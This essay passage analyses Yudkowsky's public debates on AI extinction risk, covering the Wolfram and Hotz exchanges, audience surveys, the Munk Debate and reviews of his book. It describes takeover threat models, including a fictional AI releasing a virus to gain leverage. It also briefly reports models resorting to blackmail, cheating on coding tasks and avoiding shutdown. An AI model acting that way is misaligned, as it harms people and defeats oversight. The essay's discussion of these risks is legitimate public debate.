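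The listener who quotes this thinks it explains why Wolfram isn't more worried. On this reading, he trusts only theories built from physical facts, so he won't accept general claims about smart agents and what they want. A commenter replied that governments can set policy without first solving ethics, because they can take people's preferences as given. The commenter is right about the practical question, since almost everyone would rather not be killed, and whether AI will kill them is a question of fact that doesn't depend on ethics.

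Wolfram's detour into physics had a similar problem. He argued that our idea of space depends on how fast we think. Light crosses a city 30 kilometres wide in a ten-thousandth of a second, so we seem to see the whole city at once, but to a mind running a million times faster the crossing would seem to take 100 seconds. Such a mind might describe the world in a way that was valid but alien to us. Wolfram added that its behaviour would still appear to us to follow our physics. One viewer pointed out in *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* that we can therefore keep our own description and ask whether the AI kills us.

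### Can a program want something?

About an hour and a half in, the discussion came closer to Yudkowsky's argument when Wolfram questioned whether a computer program can want anything. He suspected that people who use the word are treating a machine as a person, since a program follows its rules and a complete account of them would explain its behavior without mentioning wants.

Yudkowsky answered that you can describe a system by the outcomes it steers towards, and use that description to predict what it will do. A thermostat, for example, keeps the boiler on longer if someone opens a window and switches it off sooner if the sun comes in, so the room stays near 20 degrees. You can predict all of this by saying that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, without knowing how it is wired or supposing that it has feelings.

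The conversation with Wolfram got further than the earlier interviews. Yudkowsky called it "a fine conversation" in remarks included in *AI #90: The Wall*, one of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly roundups. He was pleased to have explained exactly what it means for something to pursue a goal, which he seldom gets to do. He also wanted to have the conversation again with a scientist who had different priorities.

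But agreeing on what the word means doesn't show that it will apply to future AIs. People describe a thermostat this way because they have seen it correct for open windows. Yudkowsky is predicting that future AIs will correct for whatever people do to stop them, over years and in every kind of situation. Machine Learning Street Talk describes Wolfram as doubting that AI systems would necessarily develop such goal-directed behaviour, and he can accept the definition and still doubt this.

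### Accidents of training

Wolfram then asked how machine learning produces behaviour that nobody designed. He has compared training to building a stone wall from whatever rocks are lying around. The builder keeps any rock that fits the gap, including bumps and hollows that serve no purpose. A trained network may likewise contain accidental features that did no harm during training but matter a great deal later.

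Lauro Langosco and colleagues had demonstrated something like this in 2022. They trained an AI on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the AI often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin during training.

*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, written by a viewer who already believed that AI will kill everyone, describes this as the point where the conversation became worth hearing. In this viewer's account, Wolfram reasoned that an AI will probably end up with at least one goal its makers didn't intend, but he doubted that a goal picked at random is usually lethal. He compared goals to the patterns on mollusc shells, which are so varied that it is as if nature had tried every simple rule for colouring a shell. Most of the patterns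 serve no known purpose, and the molluscs get by. He suspected that goals would be similar, and that each would have some place in the world.

The comparison leaves out Yudkowsky's fear that a capable AI with a goal would change the world to suit that goal, which a pattern on a shell doesn't do. But Wolfram was right to ask how common lethal goals are, because the risk depends heavily on the answer. Suppose an AI picks up twenty unintended goals, and each has an independent 5% chance of being one that leaves no room for people. The chance that at least one is lethal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the total is only about 2%. The calculation ignores any goals that would lead the AI to protect people, which it might also pick up by accident.

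Even the viewer who shared Yudkowsky's conclusion couldn't fill this gap. They expected disaster because programmers make mistakes, but had the impression that Yudkowsky would be nearly as worried about a program that did exactly what its makers wrote. They could see why an AI told to build as many factories as possible would be dangerous, but not why an AI would pursue almost any useful goal just as hard.

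A commenter tried to explain why an AI would take over the world, using Yudkowsky's example of copying a strawberry cell by cell. The commenter said this would take decades of new technology and a nuclear war could interrupt the work, so the AI would have a reason to take over first. The viewer thought disabling the weapons would be easier. The commenter answered that governments would repair them or build more, and that anyone able to prevent this permanently would have as much power as someone who had taken over. That is a decent argument for one very ambitious goal, but it doesn't cover an AI that settles for a reasonable chance of success, or one whose task takes only a few days.

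### If nobody can predict the steps, can anyone predict the end?

Irreducibility is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions. That applies equally to a story in which the AI orders proteins by post and everyone dies in the same second, and to a company's claim that, after testing a model for a month, it knows what the model will do in situations nobody has tried.

Irreducibility weakens confidence in safety more than it weakens a forecast of doom. Calling a powerful system safe means claiming that it will avoid catastrophe at every one of billions of steps, and irreducibility means that nobody can look ahead to check. A forecast of doom is only about the outcome, which many different sequences of steps could produce. Engineers can still design for safety, for example by cutting off a system's access to equipment it could misuse, because that protection doesn't depend on predicting what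 the system computes. Yudkowsky would say that a superintelligence would find a way around the restriction.

But irreducibility doesn't support the forecast of doom either. You can predict the width of the Rule 30 pattern because it follows from the rule, and you can check the proof in a minute. Yudkowsky needs a regularity of that kind for AI, and "we can't tell what it will do" isn't one. Unpredictability alone is a reason to be careful and not to be sure of the outcome.

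His candidate for the regularity is the one he gave on Bankless, where he said he couldn't predict Stockfish's next move but could predict that it would win. Chess players have a formula for this. If the stronger player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a gap of 800 points this comes to 1/1.01, or about 99%, and the formula uses no information about openings or tactics. So Yudkowsky is right that someone can be very sure of an outcome while knowing almost nothing about the steps that lead to it.

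The formula works because ratings summarise many past games, and there have been no games between humanity and a superintelligence. It also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish starts without its queen, a strong grandmaster can beat it, and an AI that starts without factories, soldiers or legal rights may be in a similar position. Yudkowsky would answer that a large enough advantage in skill makes up for any handicap. He may be right, but then his forecast depends on the size of the advantage, which the chess example doesn't show. Anyone can also check predictions about chess programs against thousands of finished games, whereas Barnett and colleagues call stories of doom unfalsifiable.

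Wolfram's idea may be most useful when applied to the AI itself. He told Reason that AI can't generally jump ahead and predict how a scientific process will turn out. If that's also true of a superintelligence, it can't skip the slow experiments that new technology normally needs, and those might attract attention. This limit is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because engineers work around it every day by using parts whose behaviour they understand, and an AI would only have to predict the world better than its opponents do.

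Wolfram also said that he has long been used to computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the whole universe as smarter too. This helps explain his calm, but Yudkowsky is worried about an AI that would change its plans in response to people's defenses, which natural systems like the weather don't do.

### What did each of them concede?

Wolfram conceded more than Yudkowsky did, though not very much. According to a commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, Wolfram said in his closing remarks that he "could be convinced" and that he understood Yudkowsky's point better than before. He was admitting that the argument deserved more thought, though the commenter called this a partial concession. Wolfram also said that he couldn't do much of that thinking "in real time".

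Wolfram still lacked Yudkowsky's intuition that a smart system with almost any goal ends up killing everyone, so he wanted the rough calculations made firmer. The post's author found this exasperating, since Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to give him that intuition. But Wolfram's request was fair. Two people with different intuitions about the same step can't settle it by restating them, and figures would at least have shown where they disagreed.

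Yudkowsky clarified his position but didn't soften it. When Wolfram suggested that Yudkowsky might limit consciousness to things with the exact design of a human brain, Yudkowsky said he didn't hold that view. None of the listeners who wrote about the conversation describe him as becoming less sure that AI will kill everyone.

### How did listeners judge it?

Sympathetic listeners disagreed about when the conversation became productive. The LessWrong poster was "incredibly frustrated" for the first hour, because Wolfram kept raising points that Yudkowsky had covered at length in 2008, but felt that "a miracle happens somewhere in the second hour". The poster still wasn't sure how Wolfram had got anywhere near the main argument, and wondered whether the detours had been necessary. They found him more interesting than Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021 and knew far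 more about the subject, because Wolfram followed up the question of where strange goals might come from.

Bill Benzon, in New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), thought the meeting of minds came later, in the fourth hour. He builds some of his own work on Wolfram's ideas, so he was more patient with irreducibility than most of Yudkowsky's readers. He had expected the two to talk past each other and thought they did much better than that, but he found it hard to recommend the whole recording. He believed someone could write up the material on computation and AI risk in about 2,000 words, whereas the recording runs 4 hours and 18 minutes, or nearly 39,000 words at 150 words a minute.

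The two verdicts are compatible. The first listener was relieved to hear relevant questions, while Benzon was waiting for the two men to make progress on them. According to the episode's outline, the discussion of AI motivation starts at 1 hour 35 minutes, and the one on goals and human extinction starts only after three hours.

Other LessWrong commenters were harsher about Wolfram. One recalled Yudkowsky saying, roughly, that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram wanted to define fire first. The same commenter complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility when the argument didn't seem to depend on it. But the commenter also blamed Yudkowsky for dwelling on contrived examples and failing to persuade people who don't already know his ideas.

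In the comments on *AI #90: The Wall*, a viewer defended Wolfram's habit of picking at every detail, even when he feels like agreeing, as a scientist's way of learning. Another thought that a scientist should at least skim his guest's main writings before a four-hour public discussion. The first viewer answered that many people learn more from watching Wolfram meet the argument for the first time than from hearing two experts start in the middle. This is true of the part about accidents of training, where his unfamiliarity led him to a good question, but it's a weak defense of the hour before it.

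Reactions from people hostile to Yudkowsky are mostly reported secondhand. The LessWrong commenter who reported Wolfram's concession had seen supporters of "e/acc", a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, say on Twitter that Yudkowsky "got destroyed". The commenter was sure they hadn't watched the conversation.

One viewer thought Wolfram would probably keep thinking about the argument, and so gave a 20% chance that within 18 months he would publicly oppose further work on the most ambitious AI systems, and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic. The remaining 74% covered silence or continued open-minded questions. Nearly a year later, in *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), Wolfram explained that language models, like people, can't run code in their heads, and recommended his company's language as the best tool for them to use when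 they need to run it.

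## Did these appearances change anyone's mind?

These appearances probably changed the minds of some listeners and very few opponents, but nobody seems to have surveyed the audience of any of the six conversations before and after. We can only look at similar events where someone did, and judge how much they have in common with a podcast.

Yudkowsky might have persuaded the person he was talking to, persuaded listeners, or only made people notice a subject they had never thought about. Hotz did not change his mind during their debate, but we can't infer from that whether anyone in the audience did.

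### Why views and comments can't answer the question

The Fridman interview's 1.8 million views don't measure how many people it persuaded. Comments are better evidence, but very few listeners write one, and those who do rarely mention what they believed beforehand. Even if 200 people had commented that the Bankless episode convinced them, that would be fewer than one comment per thousand views.

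Most of the detailed comments also come from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already knew the argument. A few people there said they had changed their estimates after the Hotz debate or the exchange with Pope, mostly becoming less worried or expecting to have more time. There is no way to tell how typical they were.

People who choose to hear the case also differ from the general public. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before the talk, 93% of the attendees they could track already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters who were given the same sentence in a 2023 poll. After the talk, 96% of the attendees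 agreed. Someone who surveyed them only afterwards might have credited Soares with all of that agreement instead of a three-point increase.

### The Munk Debate

The audience voted before and after a large public debate at the Munk Debates in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the organisation behind the six-month pause letter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against. None of them worked for MIRI. The motion was much weaker than MIRI's case, since someone with a P(doom) of 5% could vote for it and still think Yudkowsky badly wrong.

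At the start of the Munk Debate on AI, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' own page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing against the motion, which left roughly 64% in support, and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners. *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, on the technology blog Global Nerdy, puts the swing at four points.

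A Munk Debates notice from the following week says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but a swing measures the net change in votes, not how many people switched. Suppose 1,000 people voted, 670 of them for the motion, and 9% of each side switched. About 60 people would leave the majority and 30 would join it, so the motion would lose three points even though 9% of the audience had changed their minds. Both teams would have persuaded the same share of their opponents, but the team that started ahead would lose more people because it had more supporters to begin with.

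Even the three-point drop in support is doubtful, because the voting system failed at the end and the organisers had to collect votes by email. Support would also have appeared to fall to 64% if nobody had changed their mind but 50% of the supporters and 57% of the opponents had answered the email. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* suspected that the change was within the margin of error.

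Another commenter there had moved towards Bengio, against the trend. He thought LeCun and Mitchell argued better, but he already knew and agreed with their arguments, so only Bengio could tell him anything new. If many people respond like this, a debate can move an audience towards the side they think argued worse.

The Munk result is more relevant to the Hotz debate than to the interviews, because the Munk audience heard prepared opponents answer every claim. Bankless listeners heard only Yudkowsky and two hosts who didn't know enough to disagree with him. It's also unclear whether Yudkowsky would have done better than Bengio and Tegmark in the Munk debate. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* complained that the two never clearly explained, step by step, how a catastrophe would happen, and thought Yudkowsky was especially prone to the same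 fault.

### An hour with Nate Soares

The event in the Harvard survey was closer to MIRI's own appearances, since the speaker, Soares, was from MIRI and making its case. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections Kestin had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was the point Hanson, Pope and Patel had all made, that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

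About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies go on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares converted to their midpoints. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

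The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the arguments:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. The drop among the experts comes from two people, so it could easily be due to chance.

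This is the best evidence that a conversation of this kind can persuade listeners, but it has several weaknesses. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk with Kestin, who moderated it. The study had no comparison group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after a lecture on something else. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey, as Soares and Kestin acknowledge. Half the audience didn't complete both surveys, and if none of those people changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience was only about three points.

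The timing of the survey could also partly explain the pattern in the table. People answered the question about their prior knowledge after the talk, so those who had just heard nothing new may have been more likely to answer "a great deal". That would make well-informed people look harder to persuade than they are.

Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all, and they take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That's plausible, but a one-sided or misleading talk could have the same effect. A newcomer who has heard only the best case for a claim usually feels surer of it than someone who has also considered the objections. Kestin did raise some objections, but Soares could answer them and no critic was there to reply.

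The result may still be a reasonable guide to Bankless, where most of the audience had come for cryptocurrency and many were presumably newcomers. They probably also began with lower estimates than the Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Within the Harvard sample, though, a person's starting estimate didn't predict whether it would change. But the talk took place in March 2026, when AI was far more capable than in 2023, so the same words may have sounded more believable. The survey also ended when the event did, so it didn't measure whether the change lasted.

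A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers decide who sees what. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

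So even a headline can raise concern a little, including among people who aren't unusually receptive. But the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of four hours of argument, which can put people off as well as persuade them. It also compared messages, not speakers, so it doesn't show whether this message is more or less persuasive coming from Yudkowsky.

### Persuading an opponent

In April and May 2023, while Yudkowsky was giving his long interviews, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held a much more careful debate on the same question. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The worried group were specialists recruited through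 the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project. The team published a later version of the paper in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing to each other and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, about twenty times the length of the Patel interview, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many of those who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

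Misunderstanding, which people often blame for failed debates, doesn't seem to explain this result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. It was more of a problem in Hotz's debate with Yudkowsky, where Hotz repeatedly and mistakenly announced that they agreed about foom. The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would think better than people in nearly every economically important field.

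The two groups disagreed more about how fast AI would change the world and about what counts as evidence. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which made up most of what Yudkowsky said on these podcasts.

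The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations. One of the best tests that Rosenberg and colleagues identified was whether METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups. Both groups also said they would be strongly influenced by whether their peers changed their minds. This suggests that Hinton's and Bengio's public warnings may have influenced some experts more than further debate would have.

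The twenty-two people were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they are more like Hanson or Hotz than a podcast audience. Their result makes it unsurprising that ninety minutes on a livestream changed neither speaker's mind. Opponents can still change their views under better conditions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with someone they disagreed with. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% called it complicated. Few abandoned their original theory. These scholars had also designed studies together and seen the results, while Yudkowsky and his opponents had no new evidence to consider.

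Liron Shapira has tried more often than most people to change an opponent's mind in public. He hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast on which he defends roughly Yudkowsky's position, and he puts the chance of civilisation ending by 2040 at about 50%. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a joint episode with another podcast, he said that guests almost never change their minds. His greatest success was one guest whose P(doom) rose by five percentage points.

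He blames the guests because he thinks most of them argue like pundits or school debaters, making points and protecting their egos instead of saying what would change their minds and letting him attack that. He may be right, but he has a stake in the answer, and he chooses guests who already have a public position to defend. He also compares himself to a video game player who stays in one good spot and shoots at whoever comes past, which suggests he doesn't expect to change his own mind much either.

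Shapira did name one change in his own views. He used to dismiss the worry that people could gradually lose their economic power to AI without a sudden takeover, but a conversation with one of his guests, the researcher David Duvenaud, helped persuade him to take it seriously. This gave him another reason for the conclusion he already held.

Eneasz Brodski, a host of the other podcast, thought it was a mistake to expect anyone to change their mind in one conversation. He had once defended belief in God in online arguments, and it took him months to give up that belief. He compared *Doom Debates* to the public debates about atheism in the 2000s, where the speakers hardly ever persuaded each other but, he believed, gradually persuaded audiences. That's possible, though the share of Americans with no religion had been growing since the 1990s, so the debates may have been as much a result of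 that change as a cause of it. If Brodski is right about how slowly people change their minds, surveys taken right after an event could miss much of its effect.

### Getting people's attention

Public concern about AI rose in the months when Yudkowsky became well known. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans the same question twice, the share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. But the question covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction. Between the two polls, millions of people also tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, Hinton left Google and began warning about the danger, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement about extinction. Nobody can separate the effect of a few podcasts from the effect of these other events.

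In a June *Fortune* column, *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, Meyer (2023) wrote that people warning of doomsday now dominated the public conversation about AI. He attributed the public's fear to "a host of big names" who kept repeating the warning. This explanation is a guess, and he doesn't mention Yudkowsky.

AI researchers show no similar rise. In surveys in 2022 and 2023, they were asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% both times. Many people round to 5%, so a small change wouldn't show up, but a large one would have. Duleba at MIRI hoped these researchers would test the arguments.

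People can also become concerned without ever hearing MIRI's argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. It found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is part of the standard argument. So at least 57% agreed without having heard of the term. Some of them may have known the idea under another name, but most must have agreed for reasons other than the standard argument.

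Shapira measures his progress by how much people watch his show. He said that people were watching 30,000 hours of it a month and that the figure was doubling about every three months. Watch time is a sensible measure for running a podcast, but like a view count, it doesn't show whether viewers are changing their minds or just enjoying the argument.

But attention may matter even when it persuades nobody. Six of the worried participants in the forecasters' study lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. They still thought the danger was serious, but were a little more hopeful that someone would address it.

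## Was the format to blame for the complaints?

Many of the people who complained about these conversations agreed with Yudkowsky. They said he skipped steps, relied on analogies and left good objections unanswered. Podcasts and debates could encourage all of these faults, in which case the argument might be better than it sounded. The book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows a rough check. They had time, an editor and a website for the details, so any fault caused only by talking live should be missing from the book.

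### Attack and defence

In a debate about doom, one person usually defends a fixed position while the other picks the topics. The Hotz debate went this way. A LessWrong commenter thought the arrangement was stupid given what each side had at stake, and felt that "whoever's playing defense has mostly already lost" in public communication.

The commenter compared such a debate to explaining general relativity to people who have never heard of it while an opponent keeps interrupting and occasionally misuses a term. At the end, the audience decides whether the theory is correct. The opponent only has to cause confusion. The commenter thought people worried about AI should instead outline the main argument, mention the experts who share their worry, and leave their opponents to struggle with the technical details. The commenter hadn't watched the debate, so the objection was to such events in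 general.

That advice suits a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Someone who says only that AI might kill everyone can cite the 5% median from the surveys of AI researchers and ask opponents why they are so sure it won't. Yudkowsky says it almost certainly will, so the same figure counts against him, and he has to give his own arguments for a much higher probability.

Another commenter distinguished three positions: AI might be safe, it might cause limited problems that people can contain, or it might kill nearly everyone. An opponent who disproves one necessary step of the third position has refuted it, even if the second could still be true. The first commenter replied that rapid self-improvement, the step Hotz attacked most, isn't necessary.

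Yudkowsky would carry most of the burden of proof in an essay too, because he makes the strongest claim. The live format adds a different disadvantage because his opponent can change the subject whenever an answer is going well or badly.

### Nobody finishes an argument

After watching the Hotz debate, Miessler complained that about 90% of such discussion is "heat instead of light" because speakers never isolate a disagreement. He proposed a five-step procedure, which the table applies to Hotz's claim that people will have time to prepare for superintelligence.

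| Step | What the speakers do | Applied to "we have time" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the disagreement | Hotz thinks a slow arrival would save us, and Yudkowsky doubts it |
| 2 | Address the other side's position on it | Hotz says that more time would let people solve alignment |
| 3 | Listen to the rebuttal | Yudkowsky says the people working on alignment won't solve it |
| 4 | Decide whether that resolves it | It doesn't, because on Bankless he said people could do it with fifty years and unlimited retries |
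| 5 | Repeat steps 2 to 4, or start on another disagreement | Ask whether failures of weak AIs would teach people how to align strong ones |

Hotz and Yudkowsky got as far as the third step. According to one viewer's notes, Hotz then moved on to what politicians would want to know before they acted. Miessler thinks speakers in these debates produce dozens of versions of the second step and never reach the fourth, like fighters in an old martial arts film who make a lot of impressive movements when they could just hit each other.

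More care with the first step would also have helped. By the same viewer's account, Hotz said there would be no superintelligence within ten years, but also that AIs might surpass humans at all tasks in that time, including designing AI and manipulating people. The two statements are compatible if he meant that an AI could outperform any one person but not humanity as a whole. In that case, he was granting Yudkowsky that very dangerous machines could arrive within a decade, and the debate should have been about what happens after that.

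The procedure is harder to follow than it looks. Miessler's own sample entry reads, in effect, "Point: we have time. Counterpoint: we don't, see evolution and GPT-4." He argues that GPT-4 came only a few years after GPT-2, and that even blind evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly. Both facts are about how soon superintelligence might arrive, but Yudkowsky disputed whether extra time would save anyone. Miessler had notes and no opponent, and he admitted that he might get flustered in a live debate.

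The moderator would also have to carry out the fourth step, because two opponents will rarely agree that one of them has lost a point. But Patel had promised to mostly stay out of the way. Miessler suggested keeping the points and counterpoints in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. People could then add to a dispute over months instead of starting again at each debate.

Even a well-run procedure might not lead the speakers to agree. The forecasters who argued for eight weeks could summarise each other's positions well but still disagreed widely at the end. Their readers at least learned what the disagreement was about, while viewers of the Hotz debate had to work that out for themselves.

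### Analogies and friendly hosts

The viewer whose notes recorded Hotz's timing claims thought that discussions like this one tend to cycle through ten to twenty metaphors and talking points with small variations. Speech encourages this because listeners can't turn back to check a definition but will remember a metaphor, such as the one describing some AIs as moons and others as suns.

The image of the sun caused trouble when Yudkowsky and Hotz argued about it without ever agreeing on how large a difference in ability it stood for. Early in the debate, Yudkowsky had asked what gap would be fatal, but Hotz asked about timing instead of answering. An answer in plain terms, such as "a thousand times faster than us and better than our best engineers", would have given them something to test.

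How well an analogy works can also depend on the listener. A sympathetic LessWrong reader found the evolution analogy persuasive, but only because evolution had long been central to how they saw the world. The reader thought most people know about evolution but don't use it to think about other things, so comparing it with AI training wouldn't help them much.

A host who knows the subject can ask what an analogy leaves out. The Bankless hosts didn't know it well enough to do that, and they let Yudkowsky mention Paul Christiano's opposing view without describing it. Patel, who knew the subject better, got more detailed answers. The fault is in how hosts and guests are matched rather than in the format, since an expert host on Bankless could have asked about Christiano.

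### What talking did for the case

Podcasts reached people who would not have read the argument. One commenter under a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum hadn't read the book, but had heard enough of Yudkowsky and Soares on podcasts to judge their case. The commenter wanted them to focus more on empirical evidence.

Long interviews also gave Yudkowsky room to answer objections that a short article would have had to leave out. The poster who recommended the Patel interview on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted someone to compile the best exchanges from such interviews into an FAQ. They found these exchanges persuasive because they show the thinking behind a claim.

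Live objections sometimes showed where the speakers actually disagreed. Hotz was "so glad" that he and Yudkowsky had "reached an empirical point of disagreement" about whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate. He named a second disagreement, over whether AIs would write software in formal languages such as Coq and Lean, which let a computer check a proof that a program is correct. Hotz thinks that people avoid these languages because finding a working program in them is harder, and that AIs will have the same difficulty. He expects AIs to keep writing bugs because he thinks anyone who never makes a mistake is working too slowly to compete.

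Neither man proposed a test of their dispute about cooperation, so calling it empirical was generous. A viewer later suggested one, a new prisoner's dilemma tournament in which people describe their strategies in English and a language model carries them out. The tournament wouldn't show what superintelligences will do, but it might show whether programs can cooperate reliably without letting others exploit them. The idea came out of ninety minutes of debate that many viewers found frustrating.

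Writing isn't always clearer than speech. Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued about foom largely in blog posts, where they had plenty of time to choose their words. In the comments on *A summary of the Hanson-Yudkowsky FOOM debate*, a reader who had tried several times to follow the original called the summary very helpful.

### The book and its critics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. In the first part, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect a superintelligence to have goals its makers didn't choose, and why it would win a conflict with humanity. The second part is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to Sable for cures. In the third part, they argue that nobody is close to solving alignment and that governments should stop work on superintelligence.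 A website has notes on each chapter.

Reviewers still complained of missing steps. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what the authors say and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years. The reviewer found it exasperating to "reconstruct half its argument", and even more so to have to check the online notes for an important missing step, and wished the authors had hired a better editor.

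The same reviewer identified two assumptions that the authors use throughout but barely defend. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well without giving it long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer was readily convinced that a superintelligence could kill us, having noticed as a parent how easily adults see through a five-year-old's schemes. But the reviewer finished the book as uncertain as before about whether people can shape what an AI wants.

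The assumption about goals was also the weakest step in the podcasts. Yudkowsky had been vague about it with Patel, and Wolfram had questioned it. A reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes likewise concluded in *Book Review* that the authors never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. The problem remained after two years and an editor's work, so the speed of live conversation probably didn't cause it.

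The book also still uses analogies. Barnett and colleagues complained that nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is itself a story. In the chapter that is supposed to explain why AIs will have the wrong goals, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but found "effectively zero empirical research". They accept that nobody can produce evidence from a superintelligence yet, but they want a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems.

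Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence on the website, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, which suggests that AIs learn human motives rather than alien ones. Whatever the examples prove, Yudkowsky and Soares had them available and chose to put parables in the chapter instead. A speaker in a live interview, by contrast, may tell a story because he can't remember the right study.

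Critics with little interest in the technical dispute also disliked the book. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) describes it as a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", poor analysis of technology and bad geopolitics. Transformer's *Book Review* says the message should be a wake-up call but calls the book a chore to read. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that a person can be overconfident and a serial prophet of doom "and still be right".

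### The question of time comes back

The dispute that Hotz and Yudkowsky left unfinished reappears in reviews of the book. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier disagreed with people who welcomed the book simply because it drew attention to AI risk, and wrote that details matter. One of those details was gradual progress. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she wrote that she isn't certain gradual progress will save us, but she thinks there is a strong argument that it might, which the book doesn't address adequately. Even if she agreed with all of the book's conclusions, she wrote, she wouldn't think it had made a strong case for them.

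Barnett and colleagues make the same objection, using Microsoft as an example. The company is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but nowhere near able to take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. In their online notes, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about slow progress by comparing AIs to captive dragons. However slowly the dragons grow up, they will act together to kill their captors once they are mature.

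That's an analogy where a reader wanted an argument, and the authors had unlimited space to give one. Their defenders give a clearer answer in the reply to Collier's review. In the passage she quotes, they explain that "it" in the title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system with that ability, and people can't practise on it beforehand.

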